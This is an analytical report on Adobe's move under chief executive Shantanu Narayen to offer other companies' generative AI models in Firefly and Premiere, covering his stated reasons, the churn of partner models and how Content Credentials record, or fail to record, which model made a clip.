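# Shantanu Narayen and Adobe's shift to third-party AI models

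## What Adobe announced in 2024 and what it delivered

Adobe is the American software company that makes Photoshop, the document program Acrobat and the video editor Premiere Pro, which its newer material calls Premiere. Shantanu Narayen led the company as chief executive for more than eighteen years. In March Adobe (2026) announced that he would step down once the board found a successor. The board chose Anil Chakravarthy, who ran Adobe's customer-experience business. Under the plan that Adobe (2026) published on 3 September, Chakravarthy became chief executive on 1 December 2026 and Narayen became executive chair. Narayen was therefore in charge while Adobe opened its creative programs to other companies' AI models, from the first preview to the release in Premiere, although other executives spoke for the company in most of the announcements.

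Adobe's own generative models, called Firefly, produce images, video, audio and vector graphics. Adobe (2024) reported that customers had made more than 13 billion images with them by October 2024, about a year and a half after the first beta. Adobe sells the models as "commercially safe", based on their training data and, for some customers, a promise to bear legal costs. The Firefly app now offers Adobe's models alongside "partner models", which are generative models from other firms. For all such output, Adobe promotes a labelling system called Content Credentials, signed metadata that record how someone made a file and with which tools.

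### The preview of 15 April 2024

Adobe timed the preview for the National Association of Broadcasters conference in Las Vegas. In the press release, Adobe (2024) mostly described its own work, a Firefly video model still in development and three tools that would run on it. Generative Extend would add frames to a clip that was slightly too short. Another tool would add or remove objects in a shot, and Text to Video would produce new footage from a written prompt. Adobe said the tools would come to Premiere Pro later that year.

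Adobe's language about the outside models was much looser. It showed how editors "could, in the future" use models from OpenAI and Runway to generate B-roll, the secondary footage cut in around the main shots. It also showed how a model from Pika Labs could work with Generative Extend to add a few seconds to the end of a shot. Adobe called all of this "early explorations". It did not name OpenAI's model in the press release, but in a blog post about the same demonstration it identified the model as Sora, the text-to-video system OpenAI had unveiled earlier that year.

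Adobe gave no date, price or terms of access for any of the three. Axios' *Adobe struggles to stay creator-friendly in AI push* quotes Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, on how customers would reach the outside models and what they would pay: "We haven't figured that out yet." VentureBeat noted that many of these services required their own paid subscriptions after a few trial generations, and that Sora was not open to the public.

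Adobe's firmest commitment was to attach Content Credentials to material from its applications, so that people could see which AI models were used to make it. It also committed to supporting outside models in general, but not Sora, Runway or Pika specifically. Axios reported that Adobe planned to support those three in Premiere Pro, which is a reasonable reading of the company's intent but goes further than its wording.

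### What was new, and what was not

Adobe wrote in the blog post that it already worked with third-party models in Document Cloud, the product family that includes Acrobat, and in Digital Experience, its software for marketing and customer data. Axios also reported that Acrobat already supported them. The extension to Creative Cloud, which includes Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere Pro, was new in April 2024. The change mattered because Creative Cloud's users include many of the artists who object to how AI companies gathered their training data.

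Belsky told Axios in 2024 that support for other models was not a shift away from Firefly. He expected more investment in Firefly, since most large customers would still want commercially safe models for their final work. When the first partner models arrived a year later, PetaPixel's *Adobe Shockingly Welcomes Third-Party AI Models to the Creative Cloud* described the company as "abandoning its Firefly-only approach" and suggested that this could be taken as an admission of defeat. Firefly was no longer the only choice in the creative programs, but the description is misleading about where Adobe was putting its effort. A strategy chief could hardly have said anything else in 2024, but Adobe's releases since then mostly support Belsky's account. The company released its own video model in October 2024, a fourth generation of its image model in April 2025 and a fifth that autumn.

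### Delivery, mostly outside Premiere

Adobe announced a finished tool for generating video with outside models in desktop Premiere nearly 29 months after the preview. Most of what it shipped in the meantime went into the Firefly app.

| Date | What Adobe released or announced | Outside video models in Premiere |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2024 | Firefly Video Model in limited beta; Generative Extend in the Premiere Pro beta | None |
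| 24 April 2025 | First partner models in the Firefly app | None |
| By 5 December 2025 | Sora 2 in the Firefly app | None |
| 18 December 2025 | Runway partnership; Gen-4.5 in the Firefly app | None |
| 20 January 2026 | Direct transfer of clips from Firefly Boards to Premiere | Imported clips only |
| By 9 March 2026 | Partner models in Premiere on iPhone | Veo |
| By 13 July 2026 | Generative Media Tool in the desktop beta | Veo, Kling, Luma |
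| 8 September 2026 | Finished Generative Media Tool | Veo, Kling, Luma; Adobe also named Runway |

Adobe released its own tools first. Generative Extend entered the Premiere Pro beta in October 2024, running on the Firefly Video Model rather than the Pika model used in the demonstration. Adobe put Text to Video, which it had previewed as a Premiere Pro feature, in the Firefly web app instead. Generative Extend left beta on 2 April 2025, with added support for 4K and vertical video (Adobe, 2025), so only the beta version met Adobe's 2024 target.

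Three weeks later, at a conference in London, Adobe opened the Firefly app to partner models (Adobe, 2025). The first were OpenAI's image generator, Google's Imagen 3 and Veo 2, and Flux 1.1 Pro from Black Forest Labs. Veo 2 was the only video model among them, and Google had played no part in the 2024 preview. Adobe promised models from Pika, Runway, Luma and others "in the coming months". Business customers could choose whether to turn on partner models across their organisation. In July, Adobe added more partner models to the app's video generator (Adobe, *Firefly adds new video capabilities*, 2025). At its annual MAX conference in October, it announced that outside models had reached Photoshop as well (The Decoder, *Adobe brings AI assistants and partner models to Creative Cloud*).

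Sora took longer. OpenAI launched its Sora 2 app in September 2025. On 28 October Adobe (2025) highlighted new partner models from ElevenLabs, Google and Topaz Labs but did not mention Sora. By 5 December Adobe's help site listed Sora 2 as a partner model. It probably arrived between late October and early December, but the October press release covered only highlights, so Sora 2 may have been available slightly earlier. Customers could use it in the Firefly app's text-to-video feature and in Firefly Boards, a shared canvas for collecting and trying out ideas. Adobe charged 30 generative credits per second of Sora 2 video and 90 for the Pro version, deducted from the allowance included in a subscription.

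Of the three companies, Runway formed the closest relationship with Adobe. On 18 December Adobe (2025) announced a multi-year partnership that gives its customers early access to new Runway models. The first was Gen-4.5, which for a limited time ran only in the Firefly app and on Runway's own platform. The two companies also agreed to develop video features exclusive to Adobe's applications, "starting with Adobe Firefly". In the announcement, Adobe presented Premiere mainly as a place to take clips generated elsewhere. A month later, it introduced a way to send clips from Firefly Boards straight into an open Premiere project (Adobe, *New AI-powered video editing tools in Premiere*, 2026).

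The earliest dated evidence of third-party models in a product called Premiere is *Use partner models*, Adobe's help page of 9 March 2026 for Premiere on iPhone. It lists Google's Nano Banana for images and Veo for video as the defaults for individual customers, and Firefly models as the defaults for enterprise customers.

### The Generative Media Tool

The Generative Media Tool finally brought the 2024 idea to the desktop. It was in the Premiere beta by 13 July 2026, when Digital Production's *Adobe Premiere Beta Adds Generative Media Tool* (2026) described it. Adobe announced the finished version on 8 September in *Generate and create directly in your timeline*, and its release notes list the tool in that month's version 26.5.

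In Premiere, an editor drags across an empty stretch of the timeline, types a prompt and picks a model. With some models, the editor can also sample frames from the surrounding footage to make the new clip look more like the scene. Premiere matches the settings to the sequence as closely as the model allows and shows the cost in credits before the editor generates the clip. The result appears in the timeline as an ordinary clip, with a badge that reopens the prompt so the editor can try again. This is close to what Adobe outlined for OpenAI and Runway in 2024, with other companies' models generating most of the video.

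With the tool, Adobe also settled the questions Belsky had left open. According to Adobe's *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ*, customers use every model through their Adobe subscription and pay in the same credits, with no separate account at Google or any other company. Existing contracts with those companies do not carry over. Prices vary considerably between models. At the rates Adobe listed on 4 December 2026, a second of 1080p video costs 50 credits with Veo 3.1 and 180 with the standard version of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. In July, some models were still available only to individuals because Adobe had not finished reviewing them for business use.

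At launch, users could choose a model only for video, since sound effects run on Adobe's own audio model. ProVideo Coalition (2026) reported that functions for music and background soundscapes were still in beta in September. Both arrived in November in version 27.0, which also added still image generation.

It is less certain how much working editors will use the tool. A reviewer who tried the beta for ProVideo Coalition, a trade site for video professionals, thought the outside models made it far more usable than Firefly alone would have, and was glad to stop moving files between websites and Premiere. But the results were mixed, and every clip came out as a compressed H.264 file, when professionals would prefer a format such as 10-bit ProRes. The reviewer thought the tool would be most useful for placeholders and quick B-roll, and expected that editors on network television series might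 be forbidden to use it. This is one person's experience with an early version, but it fits Adobe's 2024 argument that AI footage is a starting point for most customers.

### What became of Sora, Pika and Runway

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a great deal of scarce computing power. The closure covered the app, the website and the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. As Joe Foley noted in Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*, losing the API meant that Sora 2 would also disappear from Firefly. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the last day of the API. The table of retired models on Adobe's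 help site lists Sora 2 as deprecated, or withdrawn from support, on 23 July 2026, two months before that deadline and less than a year after Adobe's customers first got it.

There is no evidence that any version of Premiere ever offered Sora. In December 2025 Adobe listed it for the Firefly app only. The help page for Premiere on iPhone doesn't mention it, and neither do the July 2026 descriptions of the desktop beta, which appeared days before Adobe deprecated the model. None of these sources covers every model on every date, so a brief or regional trial remains possible. From January 2026, an editor could presumably have made a Sora clip in Firefly Boards and sent it to Premiere, but Adobe had demonstrated the model running inside Premiere itself. Desktop Premiere now includes one OpenAI model, GPT Image 2, which makes still images.

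Pika's model became available in Firefly Boards, but Adobe removed it on 22 April 2026. Adobe gives general reasons for removing models, such as low usage, quality concerns and expired contracts, but does not say which applied to Pika. It has not listed another Pika model in its place.

According to Adobe's own documents, Runway is the only one of the three previewed companies with a current video model in any Adobe product, but it is unclear whether Runway video is available in Premiere. Adobe named Runway among the partner models when it announced the Generative Media Tool in September, yet on the list of 4 December Runway's only entry for Premiere is Gen-4, for generating images. Gen-4.5, the video model at the centre of the partnership, is listed for the Firefly app but not for Premiere. Premiere may still offer it, because the list is an imperfect guide. The edition Adobe published on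 10 November had no entries for Premiere at all, two months after the tool's release. The video models confirmed in Premiere come from Google, Luma, the Chinese companies Kuaishou (the maker of Kling) and ByteDance, and Adobe itself.

Adobe's later partner models turned over on a similar scale. Adobe launched the Firefly app in April 2025 with four partner models. It had retired three of them by the end of October 2026, and only Flux 1.1 Pro was still on the December list. Google and OpenAI had newer image models ready to replace their retired ones, and Google also had a newer Veo.

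## How Narayen justified offering other companies' models

Narayen explained the decision at length in two interviews. The first was an hour with Nilay Patel on The Verge's podcast Decoder, published as *Why Adobe CEO Shantanu Narayen is confident we'll all adapt to AI* (2024) on 13 May 2024, four weeks after the Premiere Pro preview. The second was with Bloomberg Television at Adobe's MAX conference on 28 October 2025, and a transcript is on Dailymotion. Asianet Newsable cites Bloomberg as the source of a line from the same interview about investors misunderstanding software.

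Narayen gave five reasons for offering other companies' models: Adobe had built its own licensed model first, customers wanted the others, models differ in style, people use outside models more for ideas than for finished work, and the lasting value lies in the applications. He gave the first two in 2024 and the other three mainly in 2025.

### Firefly had to come first

Patel had asked about image generators that can copy a distinctive artist's style. According to The Verge's transcript, Narayen replied that it was "really critical" for Adobe to start with its own image model, because the company had to champion the rights of creative people. He said customers who preferred a different model could then use it through Adobe's interface, with "the appropriate permissions and policies". As evidence of good faith, he said Adobe had trained Firefly on its stock library, where it held the rights,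 and had left out Behance, its portfolio site, because its agreement with the site's users did not allow it.

By September 2025, Narayen had a second reason for building Firefly before adding other companies' models. In Adobe's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he told analysts that fitting those models into Adobe's programs was difficult, and that Adobe could do it because it had learned how such models behave by building Firefly. Only the reason he gave Patel concerns artists, since Adobe would have learned just as much engineering from a model trained on scraped images.

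Narayen described the order correctly for still images. The order was less clear for video, because Adobe previewed outside models before finishing its own, though it released its own first. Narayen also did not tell Patel that Firefly had been trained partly on AI-generated images from Adobe's stock library, as Axios had reported a month before the episode. The library accepted images made with any generator, so Firefly may have been trained on some output from the models he was contrasting with it.

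### Customers asked, and offered to take the responsibility

Narayen told Patel in the Decoder interview that other companies had not respected creators' intellectual property as Adobe had, so people might ask "why are you supporting them in some of our products?" He answered that many customers were telling Adobe "we will take the responsibility, but please integrate this in our interfaces". Adobe's Paul Saccone had already said in April, in NewscastStudio's *Adobe's Paul Saccone on Premiere Pro updates including Generative AI* (2024), that customers should have "the creative choice to use whatever they want".

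Neither man gave figures for the demand, although later use of partner models suggests that it was real. The bigger difficulty is that a customer can agree to bear the legal risk of using an output (a later section covers the contract terms) but cannot consent on behalf of an illustrator whose pictures went into the training data.

Narayen described a similar rule in Photoshop, where someone who uploads a picture for the software to match in structure or style must have the rights to it. This seems fair when the user has chosen the picture and can find out who owns it. Training data is different because the user cannot inspect it, and Narayen said that other companies were "not completely transparent yet" about theirs. He expected the courts to rule on the question eventually.

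Narayen gave his fullest reply on behalf of artists in the Bloomberg interview, after the interviewer suggested that copyright worries were fading. He disagreed, saying that high-end filmmakers still protect their intellectual property "zealously" and that artists worry unauthorised use of their likeness will cost them income. He said Adobe therefore had to "represent the creative community" by ensuring people could choose a commercially safe model.

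That helps artists somewhat as customers. An illustrator who objects to scraped training data can keep working in Photoshop and use only Firefly, and a client who shares the objection can ask for the same. But it does little for artists whose work trained the other models, which Adobe sells alongside Firefly. Narayen could have argued that those models are easy to get elsewhere, so excluding them from Photoshop would have protected nobody. I suspect this is a better defence than the one he gave, but it is hard to combine with a claim to represent the people who object.

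PetaPixel's *Adobe's CEO is Just Not on the Same Wavelength as Artists* (2024) questioned whether Narayen understood artists. The article, published five days after the Decoder episode, did not discuss partner models. It complained that to Narayen a "better" creative is "a more prolific, productive cog in the content creation machine". It also recalled that when The Washington Post asked him that March what he would tell creatives who feared that AI would replace them, he said that creatives who use AI would potentially replace those who don't.

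PetaPixel unfairly criticised Narayen's remark that Adobe is "in the business of investing in technology", as opposed to people, when he was answering a question about research spending. The broader complaint is stronger. Patel asked whether tools built around marketing pull artists towards commerce, and Narayen replied that Adobe's job was enabling people and "not doing value judgment" on what they make. That neutrality is hard to reconcile with championing one side in a dispute over training data. Narayen also named currency and pornography as areas where Adobe had drawn a line, so the company is not always neutral and could have drawn one at models trained without permission.

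### Models with different "personalities"

By October 2025 Narayen was presenting outside models as a benefit in themselves. He told Bloomberg that each would have "a different personality, a different style", and that Adobe could offer them all in one interface. David Wadhwani, who ran Adobe's digital media business, said more specifically at MAX that the best model for generating a video may not be the best for adding rain or snow to it, according to Infinity Compliance's *Adobe's Shantanu Narayen*, a repost of a Hindustan Times report. Adobe offered 23 partner models at the time, including ElevenLabs' speech model as well as general image and video generators, so the point about different tasks holds up reasonably well.

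However, the word "personality" doesn't cover quality. The interviewer had described the choice as between building in-house and getting the "best in class" from others. Narayen used that phrase for Firefly and described the other companies' models by their style. Alexandru Costin, Adobe's vice president for generative AI, spoke more directly about quality in IT Brief Australia's *Adobe deepens AI strategy with hybrid models & agentic tools* (2025). He said that Google's models had "amazing video quality" and that Adobe ranked outside models on technical quality and usefulness to professionals. Adobe evidently wanted some of these models for their quality as well as their distinct styles.

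Costin also had his own argument for partner models, nearly the reverse of the one Belsky made in an April 2024 post on Adobe's blog. (Adobe edited the post in March 2025, so the current wording may differ slightly.) Belsky expected thousands of specialised models, which customers would use much as they use plugins. Firefly would serve the most common needs, and outside models would often fill niches. By November 2025 Costin was saying that partner models let Adobe "focus our first party models on areas that are not covered by third party", which would leave the common needs to outside models and have Adobe fill the gaps.

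Neither version quite matches what Adobe did. Firefly Image Model 5, announced ten days before Costin's interview appeared, is a general image model that competes directly with Google's and OpenAI's. Many of the best-known partner models are also general-purpose systems rather than models for Belsky's niches. Costin did say the market for commercially safe models was still "huge", so the gap he had in mind may have been licensed training data.

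Belsky also compared generative AI to a "magic camera". Adobe's programs accept footage from any camera, so by this analogy they should accept it from any model. This is a sensible description of how editors work, but it doesn't answer the artists' objection that the models are built using other people's work, since a manufacturer can build a camera without using anyone else's photographs.

Variety also creates a practical problem, because a customer who builds a campaign around one model's look needs that model to remain available. Adobe withdrew Sora 2 less than a year after introducing it.

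### Ideas and finished work

In the same Bloomberg interview, Narayen said people were using third-party models "more in ideation than you're seeing in production". He said they are happy to experiment when they are only looking for ideas, but for finished work they start to ask whether they have the rights to something they will claim as their own.

Belsky had already drawn this distinction in his Axios interview, where he paired safe models for final work with greater versatility for ideas, but it seems to be new for Narayen. In the Washington Post interview that PetaPixel quotes, Narayen had described Firefly as an easy way to start coming up with ideas. Eighteen months later he gave that role largely to outside models and presented Firefly as the choice for people worried about rights.

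Adobe's comments on usage offer only limited support for Narayen's claim. On the September 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked how customers divided their credits between Firefly and third-party models. Wadhwani gave no percentages, but said that most generation was still done with Firefly, "given the commercial safety", with a "nice uptick" in the use of other models, especially for ideation and editing. Ideation fits Narayen's claim, but editing can be much closer to finished work.

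Firefly's majority may also have less to do with safety than Wadhwani suggested. Narayen told Bloomberg that Firefly features such as Generative Fill, which adds to or replaces parts of a picture in Photoshop, were perhaps the most used in Adobe's products. Customers may often have used Firefly because the features they clicked on already ran on it.

Three months later, in Adobe's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Wadhwani reported that customers had used about three times as many generative credits as in the previous quarter. Michael Turrin of Wells Fargo asked how third-party models had affected this. Wadhwani listed several causes, including more applications, more kinds of media and better models, but did not separate Adobe's models from the rest. Total credit use doesn't show how much customers used partner models, because the number of credits charged varies by model and medium. A customer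 who moves from images to video can use many more credits while making fewer things, and Wadhwani said that video use had risen sharply. Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that recurring revenue from "AI-first" products grew 150% in a year, but that category includes much more than partner models.

What Narayen's claim needs is a measure of how much partner-model output ends up in published work, and none of these numbers provides one.

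Adobe was already preparing for partner models to do more than supply ideas. On the day of the Bloomberg interview, Adobe (2025) announced partner models across Firefly, Creative Cloud, Express and GenStudio, its system for producing and distributing marketing material. Costin told IT Brief Australia that Google's models would also be available as a base for Firefly Foundry, a service that builds private models from a company's own content. In December Wadhwani described a media company using Foundry models for ideation and production, though he did not say whether any of them were built on a Google model.

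The Generative Media Tool went further in September 2026 by putting partner-model clips straight into Premiere's timeline. Narayen's distinction is still a plausible account of what customers were doing when he spoke in late 2025, since editors routinely cut with temporary footage that they later replace. But leaving a generated clip in the finished video takes less effort than replacing it, so it would be a mistake to treat the distinction as a safeguard.

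### Models as an "on-ramp"

Narayen told Bloomberg that models are "just an on-ramp", because customers who generate an image or clip then need Adobe's tools to edit, finish and deliver it. He expected the industry's attention to move from training models to running them for users (inference). At that point, he argued, the companies with the software and workflows would make the money, and model companies without a widely used interface would struggle.

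If he is right, Adobe can profit from a good new model whoever makes it. On the September call, Wadhwani said Adobe had added Google's Nano Banana to the Firefly app on the day Google released it, and that it treated each such launch as a chance to attract new users. He partly credited third-party models for recent growth. The number of first-time Adobe subscribers arriving through the app had risen 20% in a quarter. Belsky had made the underlying point in April 2024, when he wrote that Adobe's greatest value had always been its applications and services.

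Narayen also told Bloomberg that 95% of content creation "is still happening in tools where Adobe is the best". I would not rely on that number, because he did not say where it came from or whether it referred to hours, files or people.

Investors had doubts about the argument. By the week of MAX, Adobe's shares had lost about a quarter of their value that year as tools such as Google's Veo gained ground, according to a news report reproduced in Slashdot's *Adobe Struggles To Assure Investors That It Can Thrive in AI Era*. Tyler Radke, an analyst at Citigroup, saw a risk of "structural AI-driven competitive and pricing pressure". Veo was also one of Adobe's main partner models, so the company was selling access to a product that investors thought might take its customers. Futurum Group's *Adobe MAX 2025* calls support for third-party models "table stakes", something any modern platform has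 to offer. On that view, Adobe needed partner models to keep up but could not expect them to set it apart.

Adobe has also put some of its own features inside other companies' products. In December 2025, Wadhwani told analysts on the fourth-quarter call that Photoshop, Express and Acrobat functions would be available in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. He presented this as a way to find new customers. It may well be, but someone who generates a picture in ChatGPT and retouches it there has little reason to move on to Photoshop. Such users would stay in OpenAI's interface, with Adobe as a supplier.

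Adobe's financial results since then fit either view. Fortune reported record revenue of $6.40 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, but also a share price that was falling because investors feared AI agents would weaken demand for software sold by the seat. In June, Garg (2026), in *Adobe postQ*, described better-than-expected results and lingering concerns about monetisation. Revenue was up 13% on the year by the third quarter. Adobe is plainly not collapsing, but investors worry about what will happen as the new tools improve. OpenAI's closure of Sora gives Narayen some support because it suggests that even a leading company can find a video model too expensive to keep running. But Sora had its own app, so a missing interface was not the problem.

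The most obvious reason missing from Narayen's account is cost. When Patel suggested in the Decoder interview that using Sora in Premiere might be cheaper than developing an equivalent, Narayen described in general terms how Adobe balances mature and experimental products. When the Bloomberg interviewer asked whether the choice between in-house and outside models came down to cost, data or speed, he talked about responsibility to the creative community. Saving money would be a respectable motive, and it probably played some part.

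### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In May 2024 Narayen treated outside models as a concession he had to defend. He said that Adobe had done the responsible thing first, and that customers were insisting on outside models and had agreed to carry the risk. In October 2025 he assumed people would use several models and presented the choice as an advantage of buying from Adobe. He no longer quoted customers offering to take the responsibility, and said more gently that they could "decide what they're comfortable with". His commitment to a licensed option was the same in both interviews.

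Much of what Narayen newly emphasized in 2025 had already appeared in Belsky's blog post and Axios interview 18 months earlier, so Adobe's reasoning changed less than its chief executive's emphasis did. Belsky left Adobe in March 2025, according to his author page on the company's blog. Circumstances had also changed between Narayen's conversation with Patel, when he was defending a demonstration, and MAX, when he had a product to sell.

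Narayen's later comments were mostly for investors. On the December 2025 earnings call, he said Adobe had integrated partner models across flagship applications "like Photoshop, Illustrator, and Premiere". The claim looks premature for Premiere, where the first evidence of a partner model dates from March 2026.

On a call in June 2026, an analyst asked why Adobe was pushing its free products when this would hold back revenue in the second half of the year. According to VectorShift's automated summary, which paraphrases him, Narayen replied that the products and third-party model support were ready, and that the benefits would come through into 2027. If the summary is accurate, he was by then citing support for other companies' models as one reason to give up some revenue now to win more users.

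## How Content Credentials show which model was used

In its April 2024 pledge, Adobe said Content Credentials would let users see "what AI models were used to generate the content". A year later, when the first partner models arrived, it made the narrower promise that customers could "always see whether it was created with Firefly or a non-Adobe model", according to a statement quoted by PetaPixel. A label reading "non-Adobe model" would meet that promise without showing whether a clip came from Veo or Kling.

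The wording on Adobe's help site has also become less specific. In September 2025 Adobe told customers that an image's credentials would show "which model was used to generate it", and it kept that sentence in December. By 11 September 2026 Adobe had changed the phrase to "the Generative AI source". It had also replaced a commitment to "be clear when partner models are being used" with an offer of information about when they "may be used". "Source" could mean the Firefly app, so customers who need the model's name have a weaker promise to rely on. These changes don't prove that Adobe stopped recording model names.

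### What a credential contains

The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe co-founded. Software that follows the standard adds a signed record, called a manifest, to each file it produces. The manifest is made up of statements called assertions. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, lists asset creation, editing and the capture device among the subjects that assertions cover.

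Every standard manifest needs at least one assertion about actions. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, this must show whether the software created the asset from scratch or opened an existing one. If the software created content, the manifest also needs a "digital source type", a standard code for where the content came from. The code for media generated by a trained AI model identifies only that category, so it would be the same for Veo, Sora and Firefly.

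A model's name would most naturally go in the softwareAgent field, which identifies the software that carried out an action. The developer decides what to enter. A sample manifest from imgkey, an unofficial guide to the standard, names an application, "Adobe Photoshop 25.5". A valid manifest for a Veo clip could name Veo 3.1 or only the Adobe product that requested the clip.

Two features protect the record from tampering. The first is a hash, a short string calculated from the file's data. If someone alters the picture or sound, the hash no longer matches. The second is a digital signature over a summary of all the assertions, so changing the model's name later would invalidate the signature. The signing certificates follow X.509, a standard that secure websites also use. C2PA (2025) chose it partly because it was already well tested.

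The manifest of a film or composite image can preserve the history of its parts by listing other files as "ingredients", each with its own earlier manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe co-founded to promote the standard, publishes software for writing manifests. According to its documentation, the software allows at most one parent ingredient and treats other ingredients as components by default. In a film cut from many clips, the name of a video model would normally appear in a component's manifest, one level below the film's own.

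### A Veo clip from prompt to upload

Suppose an editor working in Premiere fills a four-second gap in camera footage with a clip from Google's Veo, then exports the film and uploads it to a social platform.

| Step | What the credentials can record | How Veo's name can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Import the footage | The camera, if it supports Content Credentials | Veo is not involved yet |
| Generate the clip | Creation by AI, the software responsible, Adobe's signature | Adobe enters its own product's name and leaves out the model |
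| Edit the film | Further changes, if the software supports the standard | The editor processes the clip in a program that discards metadata |
| Export the film | Premiere as the software, with both clips as ingredients | The format is unsupported, or Premiere leaves out the clip's manifest |
| Upload the film | Everything above, if the platform preserves it | The platform strips the data or displays only a general AI label |

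Adobe itself writes the first manifest for the Veo clip. In a security fact sheet for business customers, Adobe (2026) describes the Partner Gateway, which sends the prompt and any reference images to the partner's model and receives the result. The gateway then creates the credentials and attaches them before the file reaches the customer. The fact sheet was published in March, before the Generative Media Tool existed, and uses Photoshop and Illustrator as its examples, but Premiere probably works the same way.

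This design is sensible because Adobe does not have to rely on its partners to label anything. OpenAI's version of Sora for outside developers added no credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Adobe presumably used that version to offer Sora 2, so without the gateway its customers' Sora clips would have arrived unlabelled.

It is less clear whether the gateway records the model's name. For its own models, Adobe said that every Firefly file would carry the model's name and version, in *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure*, a case study it wrote for Partnership on AI. Adobe's help page on credentials in the Firefly app is vaguer. It lists the issuer, the date, the application, the actions taken and "the Adobe generative AI tool used", with no separate entry for a partner's model.

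In February 2026, an Adobe customer needed to show a client that more than 20 characters came only from Firefly models (karls74109419, 2026, *How to track which model was used to create a vector*). The drawings made in Illustrator were easy to trace, but a few had come from the Firefly web app. The customer put a JPEG from the web app through Inspect, Adobe's tool for reading credentials. Inspect showed that the image came from the app, but not which model was used. It showed nothing for an SVG vector file. This is a single case, and the JPEG's manifest may have held a model name that Inspect didn't display. It still matters because Adobe's help page had said two months earlier that this kind of check was possible.

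### Does Premiere attach credentials automatically?

Adobe automatically applies Content Credentials in the Firefly app when AI has generated every pixel, and a spokesperson told Creative Bloq that this covers all AI-generated output in the app. In most other cases, Adobe describes credentials as optional. A photographer who uses a Google model to fill one corner of a picture in Photoshop may therefore be able to deliver it without credentials, which falls short of the 2024 pledge about material from Adobe's applications.

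Premiere appears to disclose AI material automatically, while personal details depend on the user's settings. When a sequence contains at least one "Adobe AI-generated asset", Premiere notifies the editor that the exported file will include credentials, according to the help page Adobe updated on 9 September 2026. Adobe's *Now in Beta* (2024) described the same behaviour when credentials first came to the Premiere beta. A separate switch adds the editor's verified name, social media accounts and a request that AI companies not train on the work. The FAQ for the Generative Media Tool seems to refer to these details where it states that Premiere applies users' settings at export.

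Adobe has not been consistent about whether Content Credentials are optional. In *Now in Beta*, a November 2025 post, Adobe product manager Francis-Crossman17221443 (2025) told editors to "opt-in to include Content Credentials", as though the whole record were optional. He was introducing the identity features, so he may have meant only those.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a Veo clip counts as an "Adobe AI-generated asset", a term Adobe does not define on the page. Adobe first used the phrase in July 2024, when Premiere had no partner models, and has kept it since. The clip probably qualifies, because an editor requests it through Adobe's tool and receives it with Adobe's signature. An editor can look for the credentials in Premiere's export window and then check the finished file in Inspect.

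Premiere can add credentials to MP4, QuickTime and AVI video, among others, but Adobe does not list MXF, a format common in broadcasting. A customer asked about MXF in March 2026.

### What platforms do with the credentials

In an October 2025 test, Washington Post reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that the file had credentials naming Sora and OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a notice, which viewers had to open the description to see. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

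Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran larger audits. In October 2025 it reported on 516 posts of AI images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test on the same platforms with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results also varied with the device used to upload the files.

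The industry body IPTC noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Platforms can evidently label AI content well when the file carries a signal they recognise. They labelled Meta's AI images less reliably, partly because Meta used a different metadata format, which Instagram sometimes recognised and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

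These tests probably make Adobe's promise look better than it is, because Indicator counted a post as a success if the platform labelled it as AI. A viewer of the editor's film wouldn't learn from such a label that Veo was used, and might wrongly conclude that AI had generated the whole film. The tests also didn't use files exported from an Adobe product, so the results could be different for a mostly filmed sequence with four generated seconds.

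Andy Parsons, Adobe's senior director for content authenticity, acknowledged to Indicator in 2025 that "display on platforms is inconsistent" and that many platforms read the data without showing it to users. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months. By March, most were labeling more content, though from a low base. In July 2026, TikTok announced that it was taking a seat on C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). That may help, but Google and Meta already had seats when their platforms failed the Post's test.

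Adobe may keep a copy of the credentials in its cloud, where Inspect can match them to a file that has lost its metadata. In the Partnership on AI case study, Adobe explained that it finds the copy using a digital fingerprint of the image, and that it planned to add an invisible watermark. This could help an investigator or a picture editor, but an ordinary viewer would first have to doubt the video, save a copy and upload it to Adobe's site. Adobe describes this backup as applying to files made with Firefly features, so it may not cover a film exported from Premiere.

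### Narayen on whether anyone will look

Narayen has talked about credentials mainly as a defence against misinformation. In the March 2024 interview with The Washington Post, which NAB Amplify summarised, he said they identify who made something and whether AI was involved, and argued that the industry had to train consumers to check. When the interviewer, Geoffrey Fowler, asked about people who would misuse AI, Narayen replied that "the good guys" would want to attach credentials. He was conceding a significant weakness, since the people most likely to deceive are also the least likely to label their work.

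In the Decoder interview that May, Narayen called the credential "the nutrition label on a piece of content" and admitted that not everybody reads the label before eating. Nilay Patel told him this sounded "a little bit naive". Patel said that people who saw a doctored picture of Mark Zuckerberg with a beard would simply enjoy it, and that polarised voters in a heated election would not look for a label.

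Narayen agreed that some images are harmless fun. For the others, he cited the precedent of online shopping, where people learned to look for HTTPS, the sign of a secure connection, before entering a card number. He accepted that it was still "an unsolved problem" when consumers would care and how many would. He said Adobe's job was to build the infrastructure and educate people, and that "there is a missing step in all of this".

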